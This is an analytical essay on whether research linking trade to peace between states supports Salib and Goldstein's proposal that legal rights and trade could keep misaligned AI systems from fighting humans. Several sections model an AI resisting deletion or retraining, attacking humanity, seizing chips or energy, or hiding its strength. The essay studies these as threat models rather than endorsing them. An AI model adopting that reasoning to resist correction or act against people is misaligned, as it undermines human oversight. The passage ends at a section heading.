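# Why findings about trade and peace between states may not carry over to AI systems

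## What the commercial peace is

The commercial peace is the claim that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce leads peoples to depend on one another and makes their manners gentler. Immanuel Kant predicted in 1795 that a commercial spirit, which he said cannot coexist with war, would eventually take hold of every nation. Norman Angell argued shortly before the First World War that economic ties had made war among the great powers too costly. Much modern research treats trade as one of three supports for peace, alongside representative government and international law. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) calls these three Kant's tripod.

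The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have recently proposed that trade could keep humans and advanced AI systems at peace, much as it seems to do for states. Whether the research on states supports this proposal depends on what researchers found and on how trade promotes peace.

### Four ways trade might keep the peace

The most familiar mechanism is the opportunity cost of war, which is the gains from trade and investment that a party gives up by fighting. Two countries that specialise and trade are both richer than they would be alone. War interrupts that trade, so each country stands to lose these gains as well as soldiers and buildings. Garfinkel and Syropoulos's survey of the theory, *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (2025), places this idea at the centre of the liberal case. However, *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (MIT Security Studies Program,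 2026) challenges the assumption that trade ends when war starts. According to *trade war and reconstruction* (Centre for Economic Policy Research), trade between Russia and Ukraine shrank after 2014 but did not stop. But the same source puts the recovery of trade after a conflict at 15 to 20 years, so some of the loss outlasts the fighting.

Economic ties may also help rivals learn how determined the other side is. Any government can say it will fight, but a bluffer would rather not damage its own economy to press a claim. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argue that these costly signals explain the peace better than opportunity cost does, and that capital markets transmit them best because investors react quickly to political risk. Their main example is the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to Fez, Germany demanded compensation, and talks broke down in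 July. France and Britain then began to withdraw funds from German banks. By September the German currency was in danger, and in November Germany recognised a French protectorate over Morocco. In their view, Britain and France showed their resolve by putting at risk a gold standard that all three countries valued. But the withdrawals may simply have hurt Germany until it gave way. The same explanation fits their other case, the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain ordered a ceasefire one day after the United States began to sell pounds.

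A third line of argument concerns domestic constituencies, which are groups inside a state, such as exporters or investors, that have their own stake in peace or war and press the government accordingly. Trade enlarges the groups that would lose from a war. Gartzke and colleagues cite Etel Solingen's argument that outward-looking coalitions in neighbouring countries can form ties with each other and produce regional zones of peace. But they also cite Paul Papayoanou's argument that business interests in a contented state will back only the conflicts that protect them, and so may hold that state back from resisting an aggressor with which it trades.

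Finally, trade can lower the returns to conquest. A country that can buy grain or oil at the world price has less reason to seize the land that yields it. But trade can also raise those returns. In a model that Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe, two countries dispute some land and arm to get more of it. If both import goods that need a lot of land to produce, opening to trade makes land cheaper, and both arm less. If both export those goods, trade makes land more expensive and both arm more, sometimes enough to cancel their gains from trade.

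The arguments from opportunity cost and the returns to conquest can apply to a unitary actor, meaning a party that the analyst treats as having one set of aims and making one decision, whatever its internal divisions. The formal version of the signalling argument also has a single decision-maker on each side, though in practice it relies on markets whose reaction no government can easily stop. Constituencies, by contrast, exist only inside a party, and they matter only if they have some influence over whoever decides. One source of influence is accountability, a group's power to remove or punish a leader for the results of a decision.

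The division is less clean than it looks. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that decision-makers maximise national welfare, but they acknowledge that real leaders may instead serve particular groups or their own greed. A leader who does not share in the loss of trade has little reason to weigh it. Even the opportunity cost of war therefore involves internal politics, because its effect on a leader's decision depends on who bears it.

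### War as a failed bargain

Most of this theory rests on the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in its best-known form in 1995. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys 20 per cent of the total. The winner ends up with 80, so each side can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40, such as an equal split or 58 for one and 42 for the other. Because war destroys value, some peaceful division is better for both sides, so the fact that states sometimes fight anyway needs a special explanation.

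The first of two standard explanations is that the sides disagree about their strength. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of victory, each expects 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both 56. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. If each side is unsure only of how much the other minds fighting, both will accept a division in proportion to military strength, which an impartial mediator could propose. If strength itself is private information, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak side always gains by posing as a strong one.

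The other explanation is an inability to commit. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future power, but nobody can enforce that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while the odds are still even. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. Garfinkel and Syropoulos add that in a long-running dispute, victory today may spare the winner years of spending on arms, which makes an early war more attractive.

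In the model, both sides lose their trade if they fight. If peace brings each side a further 10 from trade, each side in the original example accepts any share above 30, rather than 40. The overconfident pair, who each wanted 56, now accept 46 each, and the total of 92 is within the 100 available. Trade helps less with the commitment problem, because it gives each side more to lose by breaking a promise only while both expect the trade to continue.

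Gartzke and colleagues argue that a wider range of possible deals does not mean fewer wars. In their example, A makes one offer to B over a stake of $100. Each side is equally likely to win a war, which would cost A $20 and B some amount between $0 and $40 that only B knows. They reason that A bases its offer on the average opponent and proposes to give B $30. B accepts if its costs exceed $20 and fights if they are lower. If each side would also lose $10 in trade by fighting, A knows that B has more to lose and offers only $20. The same opponents accept and refuse as before, so the risk of war is unchanged, and A has gained the $10 that trade was worth to B. They allow an exception for minor disputes, where the loss of trade can outweigh anything a fight could win.

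The example does not quite support this, because $30 is not A's best offer. By offering $40, A would satisfy three opponents in four instead of two, and would do better on average ($52.50 against $50). Once trade is added, $40 is still A's best offer, since A too now loses $10 by fighting, and even a B that could fight for free does as well by accepting. The risk of war falls from one in four to zero. Gartzke and colleagues claim a more general proof for what they call symmetric bargains, which a single example cannot refute. But the example does show that bargaining need not cancel out the whole effect of the opportunity cost.

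### Pairs of states, year by year

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of states, called dyads, which researchers observe once a year. For each pair and year, they record whether a militarised dispute began, which can mean a threat, a display of force, a use of force or a war. They compare this with the pair's trade in the previous year. To measure trade, they usually calculate the trade between the two states as a share of each state's national income and use the figure for the less dependent state. They then use a statistical model to estimate whether pairs that trade more have fewer disputes, after allowing for borders, alliances, relative power, economic growth and type of government.

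Two features of these data limit what they can show. First, disputes are much more common than wars, because a war by convention requires at least a thousand battle deaths, while a dispute may involve only a threat. Even disputes are rare. Gartzke and colleagues used 20,990 yearly observations from 1951 to 1985, covering neighbouring states and pairs that included a major power, and a new dispute began in 622 of them, or about 3 per cent. Second, the data cover only recognised states. Oneal and Russett (1999) note in *The Kantian Peace* that the data omit colonial actions, covert operations and interventions on the side of a recognised government.

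With data of this kind for 1885 to 1992, Oneal and Russett concluded that trade, democracy and joint membership of international organisations each reduce disputes, and that the benefits of trade and democracy were not limited to the Cold War. Their data omit most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam, and most Arab–Israeli pairs, because trade figures were missing. They argue that the omission weakens the evidence for their thesis, since most of those pairs were enemies that did not trade. The earlier study by Russett and colleagues, covering 1950 to 1985, found that raising both a pair's dependence on trade and the upward trend in that dependence by one standard deviation lowered the chance of conflict by 38 per cent.

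That figure is sensitive to choices that look minor. Gartzke and colleagues took nearly the same data, counted only the start of disputes, corrected for the time since a pair's last dispute, and dropped the measures of trade trends and international organisations. In the full sample, the effect of trade was still negative but not statistically significant. It became significant only in a subset of about 2,100 observations with complete financial data. In that subset, two neighbours with average characteristics had a 1.05 per cent risk of a new dispute each year, and raising their openness to capital and their foreign investment by one standard deviation cut the risk to 0.28 per cent. The subset is a tenth the size of the original sample, and Gartzke and colleagues advise caution about the result.

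The result also depends on which pairs of states are studied. Katherine Barbieri had found that trade increases conflict. Russett and Oneal (1999) replicated their critics' models for 1950 to 1992 in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* and found no relationship between trade and peace when they included all pairs of states. Trade was associated with peace among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where the great majority of disputes occur. There is a fair case for focusing on these pairs, since most of the others have little to fight over and lack the means to reach each other. Russett and Oneal also found no sign that lopsided trade raises the risk of conflict, contrary to the realist worry that the less dependent partner will use its leverage.

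### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

A correlation between trade and peace could arise because peaceful countries trade more. Firms avoid places where they foresee a war, and fighting cuts commerce directly. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (2026) uses monthly records of hostility between governments and finds that fighting and tension over sanctions both reduce trade, while routine diplomatic friction does not. If conflict determines trade, researchers whose models take trade as given may mistake existing peace for an effect of trade. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny raised this problem in 2004, as did Kim and Rousseau in 2005.

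Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied with models that estimate the effect of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade at the same time. Large countries and close neighbours trade more and also quarrel more, so a model of conflict has to control for both size and distance. They argued that the critics had not done this adequately. With those controls in place, trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. They explain the result by the losses that violence causes, which assumes that the people who decide on war care about those losses. The evidence still supported the commercial peace after this exchange, but a different choice of controls could change the result again.

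Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) separated the trade between two rivals from their trade with everyone else. In their model, information is incomplete and negotiations can break down. Trade between the rivals gives each more to lose and makes concessions worthwhile. Trade with third countries gives each an alternative supplier, so losing trade with the rival hurts less. They tested the model on disputes from 1950 to 2000, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos report that the evidence supported both predictions. Trade with each other lowers the chance that a dispute ends in war, and trade with others raises it. On this account, becoming more open to the world can make a country less restrained towards a particular neighbour. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply the approach to the United States and China, where it implies that cutting trade ties can raise the risk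 that a dispute escalates.

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, is the best attempt so far to isolate the effect of trade. It uses changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics, caused by the falling cost of air transport relative to sea transport between 1962 and 2014. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries with a long sea route and a short air route. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometres apart by ship and less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short coastal route and gained little. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq became more peaceful relative to pairs like Germany and Norway as aviation improved, political friendship is unlikely to be the reason.

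They found that trade reduces both the probability and the intensity of conflict. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the paper's economists co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that doubling trade between two countries lowers the probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent. Evidence from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, supports the same conclusion. These results largely answer the objection about reverse causation, but they do not rule out every other explanation, since aircraft also carry tourists, students and investors, who may account for some of the effect. The reduction is also relative to a small risk, so a pair of countries with a 3 per cent chance of a dispute in a given year would still have a chance of about 2 per cent after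 doubling their trade.

This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that trade between two states makes conflict somewhat less likely on average. The reason is much less certain. Gartzke and colleagues take the negative relationship between economic ties and disputes as evidence of signalling, while Hegre and colleagues take it as evidence that leaders avoid costs. A 30 per cent reduction would also look the same if exporters had persuaded their ministers not to fight. Every party in the data was a state, with a territory, a government and firms of its own, so comparing states with each other cannot show which of those features the effect required. The finding supports a claim about AI systems only if whatever produced it among states is also present among AI systems.

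## The case that trade would restrain AI systems as it restrains states

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most developed case that trade could keep the peace between humans and AI systems. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans to achieve a goal. Salib and Goldstein assume that some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from their builders' goals. The argument depends only on how the systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

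The argument applies to AI systems of moderate power. A weak system cannot resist shutdown and so poses no large threat, while people could not threaten an overwhelmingly strong one. Salib and Goldstein think there is a wide range of systems between these extremes that might win a fight with humanity but might also lose it. Such a system would face much the same choice as a state considering war.

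### The game without trade

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. A system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, so the company has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either step would prevent the system from achieving its present goals, so the system has reason to resist. If it did, the police and the courts would support the company. The company and the system therefore each have reason to disable the other permanently, because anything less would invite retaliation.

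Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AIs as a game played once, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or keeping them under total control. An attack by AIs includes anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
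| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both. The exact numbers are illustrative, but their order matters and reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the loser had, that war destroys a great deal, and that attacking is better than defending.

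Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough on its own. In their version of that game, humans still make AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better, so obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000. But this peace is fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. Humans also lose whatever AIs gain from such a right, so they always have a reason to take it back.

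### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. In the small contract game, a buyer and a seller each start with something worth 1 to them. The buyer values the seller's goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, which leaves each side with 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. A seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does equally well, so neither side has reason to trust the other and no trade takes place. If there is a court, the other side can sue over a breach, which leaves each with 2 after compensation and legal costs. Both sides therefore keep to the contract, because it leaves them with 3.

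Salib and Goldstein reject the idea of a contract in which humans and AIs agree not to attack each other, because nobody could enforce it. If one side broke the agreement and won, there would be no working court and perhaps nobody left to sue. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining model of war. Ordinary contracts are small enough to avoid this problem. For example, an AI system might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own goals. If the humans withheld the computing time, a judge could order them to provide it, and the rest of society would carry on as before.

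AIs would need property and tort rights as well as contract rights. A party that cannot keep what it earns gains nothing from a contract. AIs would also need to be able to sue over deliberate or careless harm, because otherwise people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy them. Salib and Goldstein give the cautionary example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there because they could not recover debts from imprisoned merchants.

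These rights would greatly reduce the control that AI companies have over their products. In a 2025 interview on episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Salib agreed that a company could no longer direct all of a system's time, or switch it off for offering its services to someone else. When Filan asked who would pay to build such a system, Salib suggested that the system could owe its maker a share of its revenue until the investors had earned a fixed maximum return. He acknowledged that this would work like a tax on trade with AIs, and that a tax could restore the incentive for conflict if the gains from cooperation were only just large enough to outweigh it.

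### How trade overtakes war

In each round of the combined game, both sides choose between war and trade. If both trade, each earns 3 and they play again. If one attacks while the other trades, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Any attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from any attack. The gains from trade keep growing after that, because trade creates new wealth while an attacker can seize only what already exists.

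This calculation assumes that an attack fixes the attacker's total at 5,000, whatever it has already earned from trade. The formal proof in the paper's appendix makes the same assumption. It has three rounds, each round of trade is worth 4, and a lone attack is worth 10, so trading for all three rounds earns 12 and beats attacking. But if an attacker kept its earnings from the first two rounds, it could attack in the third and finish with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round. Since they could foresee this, they would have no reason to wait and would attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first.

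The argument is stronger if the game has no fixed end, and Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that the argument requires this. Past earnings then don't matter, because each side compares the 5,000 it could take now with the trade still to come. Peace is the better choice as long as both sides expect more than 1,667 further rounds. They may not expect that many if AI models are replaced every few months.

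The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing a future gain less than a present one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would only require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is worth more. A larger gain from each contract, or a less profitable war, would restore their result. In the interview, Salib called the model very simple and said it was meant to build intuitions.

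Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack first, so mutual war and mutual trade are both stable outcomes. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or to trade, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, and trading is worth half of whatever trade would bring in. Trade then has to bring in more than 6,000 to be the better choice, which takes over 2,000 rounds instead of 1,667. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, while they are still too weak to be dangerous. Humans could exploit such systems, so sharing the gains with them would be a costly signal of peaceful intent.

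Filan asked Salib what happens if both sides can see a war coming. He cited a view he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it should do so today. Salib agreed that if the date of a war were predictable, the war would start sooner. But he said that people, companies and states usually behave as if cooperation could continue indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting serious military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee. He thinks this is because even an easy war has some downside, while trade is expected to keep bringing benefits. The example gives his argument some support, but Guatemala is no threat to the United States and is not about to overtake it. Humans might not feel as secure about AI systems that were improving quickly.

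### Why the argument needs no domestic politics

In this model, humans are one player and AIs are another, and each receives the whole gain from trade directly. The player that decides on war also loses the trade, so the opportunity cost of war restrains it without exporters having to lobby ministers or voters having to punish leaders. Salib and Goldstein take this approach from standard models of war, which treat states as unitary actors. They add that AIs may literally be unitary actors if the copies of a system share the same goals and can coordinate.

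The approach fits humans less well. Salib and Goldstein's own account of why humans would attack depends on humans being divided, since the company gets the benefits of shutting down a misaligned system while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. In the interview, Salib also named leaders' private interests as a cause of war. Their proposal addresses this through law. If an AI system has rights, its owner can no longer start a conflict on everyone's behalf by deciding to delete it. So the human side does need an institution to align the decision with the general interest, but that institution is a court rather than an election or a business lobby.

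Salib and Goldstein see little need to give AIs political rights. Their paper's introduction calls such rights "probably superfluous", although a later section says more cautiously that the theory makes no strong prediction about them. Votes might help AIs defend their property against a hostile government. But if politics is mainly a contest over public money, humans would lose whatever AIs gained by voting. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a conversation about their later paper of that name, they start from the hypothesis that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of the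 answers for governing the far future.

On this view, some other rights would make conflict more likely. AIs with a right to privacy could hide their strength, which would make compromise harder. Rights to self-improvement or unlimited copying could shift the balance of power so quickly that neither side would trust the other's promises.

Their main precedent for the rights they do support is the corporation. Almost every legal system allows corporations to make contracts, own property and sue, although corporations are not human and have different goals from the people they deal with. Filan objected that reputation, more than law, keeps most companies honest, since going to court usually costs more than the purchase was worth. Salib agreed that reputation matters but argued that it depends on law in the background. Without law, it works best in small communities whose members deal with each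 other repeatedly. He asked Filan to imagine Apple unable to enforce a large contract, recover stolen money or complain when someone threatened to burn down its headquarters.

Rights also give a corporation something to lose, so the state can impose duties on it and fine it for breaking them. Salib made the same point about Jeff Bezos, who could in theory steal the money in Amazon's accounts and move to Russia, but continued access to Western markets is worth far more to him. The corporate precedent makes it easier to believe that courts could handle contracts with nonhuman parties. It is weaker evidence about war, because no modern corporation could defeat the state whose courts enforce its contracts, while moderately powerful AI systems, by definition, might be able to.

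### The evidence from human conflict

The first draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) compared conflict between humans and AIs to competition between nations. The published version refers more broadly to competition between humans and draws evidence from several levels of society. For states, it cites research on the commercial peace, including Oneal and Russett's work and a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider. Salib and Goldstein count about twice as many studies in that review linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Such a count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and the later research on reverse causation is better evidence. For individuals, the paper cites an experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

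They also cite a 2013 study of South Asian towns by Jha, a political economist at Stanford. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean, so Hindus and Muslims in the ports had a strong reason to work together. European powers later ended the Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade. Two centuries after that, between 1850 and 1950, the former medieval ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as other towns, even though their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995 they were still only half as prone. Household data suggested that the difference came from local institutions that had developed to support trade between the two groups.

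An earlier version of the study, *Trade, Institutions and Religious Tolerance*, reported that the medieval ports were 25 per cent less likely to have a religious riot between 1850 and 1950, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It also found that violence was less widespread in the old ports during the Gujarat riots of 2002. It argued that geography, political history, wealth and religious composition could not explain the pattern.

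Jha does not claim that all trade between groups has this effect. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, an interview with him on the podcast Rocking Our Priors, sets out three conditions. First, the two groups must provide complementary goods or services, because groups that compete have a reason to attack each other. Second, each group's contribution must be hard for the other to copy or seize. A merchant's contacts in distant ports meet this condition, since a rival who took his ship would not acquire the contacts. Third, the weaker group must have good alternatives, so that it can credibly threaten to stop work or leave.

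These conditions are stricter than those in Salib and Goldstein's model, where any gain from trade is enough if repeated for long enough. If humans were the weaker group, they would have some trouble meeting the conditions, because AIs could learn to copy much of what people do and could seize land, power stations and computer chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest one way to make seizure more damaging to AIs: an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Humans could also threaten to stop working for AIs and trade only with each other, but they could not leave.

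The Indian evidence also points to a different mechanism from the one in the model, where the prospect of future trade keeps the peace. In the former ports, peace lasted for centuries after the original reason for trade had gone, so the prospect of regaining that trade cannot have restrained people. Institutions that grew out of trade with AIs might likewise continue to protect humans after their labour had lost its value. But the institutions in the ports had a long time to develop, and trade between humans and AIs might not last as long.

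### Where the argument stops working

Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. AIs might at first trade for land or computers, but once those had changed hands, trade would continue only if human labour were worth buying. They argue that comparative advantage could make it worth buying even if AIs were better than people at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so it is cheaper to pay an accountant $300. An AI system that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for more valuable work.

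Trade would restrain AIs only if people do not use up whatever AIs are short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy were the scarce input, AIs would do better to maintain their own servers and take the energy people were using. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable system might solve this problem, for example by developing fusion power. That is possible, but people would have to survive the shortage until then.

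The third limit is that the bargaining model assumes both sides lose something by fighting. An AI system that could defeat humanity quickly, with little risk and without damaging anything it wanted, would lose almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein think that only an extremely powerful system could do this, partly because people who were about to lose could destroy their own resources. They say at one point that cooperation would end if either victory became easy or trade stopped being useful to the system, but at another they require both. The difference matters because a system might be able to win easily long before it had no use for human workers.

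Trade could help AIs reach that level of power, since they could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or research to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would attach conditions to AI rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a duty to disclose how systems use their computing power. They also reply that, in their model, war is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. But they concede that a delay could make the war more destructive, or impossible for humans to win.

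Filan raised two further problems with comparative advantage. AIs might find human labour worth buying only at wages too low to live on, and explaining a task to a person might take more effort than doing it. Salib accepted that both could happen, and that a large surplus of workers could push wages down almost to zero. Guive Assadi, who also supports property rights for AIs, told Filan in episode 48 (2026) that his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's because, in theirs, AIs still want to employ people.

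Salib replied to Filan that both sides only have to think trade might last forever, because a visible end date would give them a reason to fight now. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to investigate how long human labour will remain valuable. Salib considered this but decided that, on balance, it is better to know, since people could use the knowledge to shape what happens.

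## Business groups that lose by war, and what AI systems have in their place

In Salib and Goldstein's game, the player that decides on war also loses the trade. In a state, different people usually make the decision and bear the loss. When a cabinet decides to fight, for example, a company that sells machine parts to the enemy loses its customers. Many political scientists think that trade restrains states because such companies can influence the cabinet. If they are right, the evidence from states is a poor guide to AI systems unless something inside an AI system restrains it in the same way.

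### How a lost customer becomes a change of policy

Studies of the commercial peace usually treat the cost of war as a loss to the whole nation. Kellogg (2017), in *How the Power of Business Affects the Commercial Peace*, sees a problem with this, because most scholars of international relations think elites, rather than popular opinion, drive foreign policy. Firms also do the trading, not states, so the theory has to explain how a firm's loss affects the people who decide on war.

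The trade losses from a war fall unevenly. Suppose a war would cost a country of 50 million people $5 billion in trade. Split equally, that would be $100 each, and few people would go to much trouble to save $100. But if half the loss fell on 20 exporters, each would lose $125 million and could easily justify paying for lobbyists. The general public finds it harder to organise. McDonald, in *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, notes that people who oppose a war may leave the protesting to others, because it is a burden and they would benefit from the protests anyway.

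According to Kellogg, exporters and investors can reach the government through lobbying, campaign donations, seats on official councils, appointments to government posts, and the friendships that form when future ministers and executives attend the same universities. Firms can also have influence without doing anything, because a government that expects them to invest less if it threatens war may change course before any of them complains. Kellogg acknowledges that this kind of influence is hard to detect.

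Jonathan Kirshner, whose research Kellogg summarises, found that bankers and others in finance are consistently cautious about war. When capital moves freely between countries, an aggressive state may face capital flight, a falling currency and higher interest on its loans. Its own bankers can point to these costs when they argue for restraint. This pressure is weakest in large, self-contained economies such as China's. Stephen Brooks, whom Kellogg also discusses, thinks that business in advanced economies no longer needs to lobby against war, because leaders already know what it would cost them. His version of the mechanism is close to a simple opportunity cost.

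Businesses have less influence over a government that does not need their money. In Kellogg's summary of McDonald's theory, a government that owns a large share of the economy can reward its supporters from its own income, so it can ignore the firms that would lose from a war. McDonald concludes that private property and competitive markets are what make trade peaceful, and that they have historically done more for peace than democracy.

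Kellogg applies her theory only to disputes in which a state threatens, mobilises or uses military force. She does not expect business to prevent milder quarrels, since countries that trade more also have more to quarrel about. She also argues that business must have influence in both countries, so that each government can trust the other to put their shared prosperity first when a dispute arises.

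### Lobbies that push towards war

Some groups gain from war or from preparing for it. According to Paganelli and Schumacher (2018), in *Do not take peace for granted*, Adam Smith warned about this. He thought that trade would naturally create bonds of friendship between nations, but that politically powerful special interests and heavy public borrowing could together stir up enough envy to cause wars and destroy those bonds.

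Tariffs can strengthen the groups that favour war. McDonald (2004), in *Peace through Trade or Free Trade?*, argues that protection from foreign competition gives some industries a privileged position at home. It also weakens the exporters and importers who would oppose an aggressive policy, and it wins the government political support that can be used to build up its forces. His statistical tests linked free trade, rather than the volume of trade alone, to less conflict between states. Two countries could therefore trade a great deal while the most influential groups in each had little interest in peace.

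Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how narrow interests can lead a country into a policy that harms it as a whole. The groups in his account include industries and parts of the state, such as the armed forces. No group is strong enough to get its programme adopted alone, so they trade support, which political scientists call logrolling.

Groups that support each other's demands can leave the country worse off. Suppose three groups each want a different military programme. Each programme is worth 10 to the group that wants it and costs the country 30, of which each group pays 2 and the rest of the public pays 24. A group that considered the other two programmes on their merits would oppose both. But if all three groups support each other, each gains 10 and pays 6, so together they gain 12 while the public loses 72. The damage may be greater if each programme makes a different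 enemy. Before the First World War, German heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, while the landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)* summarises Snyder as arguing that none of these groups really wants a war, but their combined demands produce a belligerent policy.

The groups cannot openly ask the public to pay for expansion that benefits the groups, so they argue that it will make the country safer. Politicians repeat the argument to hold the coalition together, and many of them come to believe it, which makes the policy hard to reverse. Snyder tested the theory on Germany before the First World War, Japan between the wars, Victorian Britain, and the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War. In a later essay, *Imperial Temptations*, he wrote that arguments for expansion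 as a source of safety had driven every major case of imperial overstretch.

Kellogg thinks business has less reason to want war today. An industry that suffers from imports can ask for a tariff, which is cheaper than a war and easier to get, so it will usually stay neutral. Firms can buy raw materials or invest in foreign mines, and Kellogg cites Brooks's finding that since 1965 no state has fought to secure resources for an influential industry. This is a fair reply to the idea that companies get states to send armies to open markets. It is less effective against Snyder's account, because the coalitions Snyder describes include military bureaucracies and the Cold War cases continue well after 1945.

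### Looking for exporters inside an AI system

Suppose an advanced AI system runs as a million copies. Some sell engineering work to human customers, some do research, and others manage data centres. A war with humans would end the engineering sales, so the system as a whole has something to lose.

However, no single copy bears the loss. When a war ruins an exporter, its owners lose their own money, and the arms makers who profited do not compensate them. A copy that sells engineering work has no money of its own. If every copy has the same goals and cares only about achieving them, the sales copies lose exactly what the research copies lose. They would support any war that served those goals, even if it ended their own line of work. A company's sales staff are different because they have careers to protect.

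The copies might not be so selfless. One that had spent months on a project with human partners might come to value the project itself, or its own continued operation, and war would then harm it in a way that did not harm the others. To prevent the war, it would still need some influence over the decision. Copies that can easily exchange messages would have little trouble organising, but human exporters have influence mainly because the government needs their taxes, donations or investment. If the rest of the system could reassign a copy's chips and close its accounts at any moment, that copy could only give advice. Its advice might correct a system that had underestimated the value of trade, but would not stop one that had correctly concluded it would gain from war.

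The system as a whole could be in much the same position as McDonald's property-rich government. If it owned its data centres and earned its own income, it would not have to raise taxes from anyone who might object to a war. Lenders could still charge it higher interest if it threatened its customers, as financial markets do with states, but only while it needed to borrow.

Salib and Goldstein could reply that a unitary AI system needs no exporters, because it already takes account of all its losses. It would behave like a state in which business had perfect access to the government. This is a good reply if exporters only inform the decision-maker, which is nearly all they do on Brooks's account.

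But exporters can also prevent wars that would benefit their country. Suppose a war would bring a state gains worth 12 but losses of 10, all borne by its exporters. A unitary party would fight, because it would come out 2 ahead. The exporters, however, might receive almost none of the 12, so they would oppose the war and could stop it if they had enough influence. The same separation of gains and losses allows Snyder's logrolling coalitions to start wars in which their country loses more than it gains. An AI system without constituencies would lack the extra protection against war that exporters provide, but it would also be free of logrolling.

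If trade reduces conflict between states mainly because exporters who would lose by war stop their governments from fighting, the finding would not carry over to a unitary AI system. If trade reduces conflict because governments avoid losses they already understand, an AI system's lack of exporters matters much less. The overall correlation between trade and peace cannot distinguish between these explanations, but case studies and statistical tests of business influence can help to do so.

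### The mechanism that Goldstein sets aside

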